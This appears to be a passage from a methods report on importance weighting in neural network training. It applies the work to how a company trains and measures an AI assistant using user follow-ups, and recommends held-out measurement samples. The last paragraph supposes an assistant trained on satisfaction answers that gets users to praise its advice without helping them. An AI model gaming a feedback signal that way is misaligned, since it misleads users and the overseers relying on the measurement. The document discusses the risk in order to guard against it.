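Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights may stop mattering if training goes on long enough. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted images of one animal up to 256 times as heavily as images of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after many passes through the data, networks trained with different weights made similar predictions.

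Weights matter when a model can't get every training example right, because they affect which ones it gets wrong. A large network can eventually get them all right, which removes that tradeoff. The result held even after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, because the networks could memorize the wrong labels too. A large language model could probably also memorize 2,000 follow-ups.

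Some common training techniques restored part of the weights' effect, including L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values in the network. Dropout, another technique against overfitting, did not help. Removing examples of one animal did change the networks' answers, and the weights did not correct for that imbalance.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical explanation. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the effect to the usual loss function rather than the size of the network. With that function, the loss on an example shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Eventually the few examples nearest the boundary between the classes determine the result, whatever their weights.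 With a loss that shrinks more slowly, weights continued to matter, and accuracy on new data was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss. But *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance* (2024) reports no consistent benefit from giving rare kinds of image 1.5 to 10 times the weight.

The problem may be smaller for language models, because developers usually stop after a few passes through such data. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. None of these studies trained an assistant on follow-ups, so the company should test whether changing the weights changes the assistant's answers.

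### When high-stakes conversations should count for more

A company may want to give high-stakes conversations more weight in training than their share of traffic, because mistakes there do more harm. It should choose that weight deliberately rather than accept the mix its sampling produced. If it decides that a mistake in a flagged conversation matters ten times as much, flagged conversations should have 17% of the total training weight, compared with their 2% of traffic and 58% of the follow-ups.

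This choice also makes the weights more even. An ordinary follow-up would count about 7 times as much as a flagged one, instead of 69 times. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size would rise from 865 to about 1,170. If mistakes in flagged conversations mattered 69 times as much, the company could train on the severity split without any weights.

### Why the trained version needs new follow-ups

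A weighted estimate from a sample is unbiased if the company fixed the model before drawing the sample. Mohanty and colleagues state this condition in their proof. Training on the sample breaks it, because the new model depends on which conversations the company drew. For example, Byrd and Lipton's networks classified every training image correctly but only 80–85% of new ones.

Using the follow-ups only to choose between versions has a similar effect. Suppose the company tries ten versions of its assistant and follows up 200 users of each. If the true regret rate is 20% for every version, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 15.6%. Training can cause a larger bias because it adjusts billions of numbers to fit the sample.

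Weights can magnify the error. If the company trains on the case of the lost residence permit, the new version may learn the right date for that question. Because that case is weighted to represent 1,179 conversations, a test on the same follow-ups would then count all of them as fixed, although the assistant might still give wrong dates for other permits.

Old follow-ups also cover only the results of the previous version's answers. If the new version advises the bookkeeper to find another job before she resigns, nobody knows how that advice would have turned out for her. The company can test the reward model before release on follow-ups it kept out of training, but to test the new assistant's effect on users, it needs conversations they have had with that assistant.

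### Keeping a share for measurement

The company can separate the two uses as follows:

1. After each update, it draws a new random sample of the new version's conversations for measurement, with known inclusion probabilities.
2. It chooses other conversations for training in whatever way is most useful, leaving out users who are in the measurement sample.
3. It keeps the measurement results away from the people who train the model until it has finished the estimate.

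*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* describes a similar precaution. The researchers trained on four simulated businesses, used a fifth to choose prompts and settings, and kept a sixth sealed for a single evaluation at the end.

Keeping only half of the follow-ups for measurement raises the standard error by 41%. In the table, the measurement share uses the best split for each quantity, and 58% of the training share comes from flagged conversations.

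| Follow-ups (measurement / training) | Standard error of the number of harms | Standard error of total severity | Serious harms in the training share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 0 | 40% | 15% | 0 |
| 1,500 / 500 | 46% | 18% | 15 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 56% | 21% | 30 |
| 500 / 1,500 | 80% | 30% | 44 |

A company that mainly wants to track rare harms should probably keep about 1,500 follow-ups for measurement. For common outcomes, splitting all the follow-ups equally between training and measurement loses little precision. If 20% of users regret the advice, the standard error of that figure rises only from about 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points.

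Frequent updates make it harder to measure harms precisely, because the company can pool data only from months when the same version was running. If it updates the assistant every three months, the pooled standard error of the estimated number of harms is 23% with 2,000 measurement follow-ups a month and 33% with 1,000.

The company can still train on the measurement follow-ups later. Once it has estimated the harm under January's version, training April's version on the same data can't bias that estimate. It could also choose the training share by lottery and count all 2,000 follow-ups towards the estimate for the version then running. Only tests of a newly trained reward model would then need to use the smaller set left out of training.

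A new random sample can still mislead if interviewers ask the same question that the company used for training. An assistant trained to make users say six weeks later that the advice was good might get them to say so without improving their lives. Some of the measurement follow-ups should use evidence that was not used in training, such as an expert's review of the answer or a letter from the landlord.
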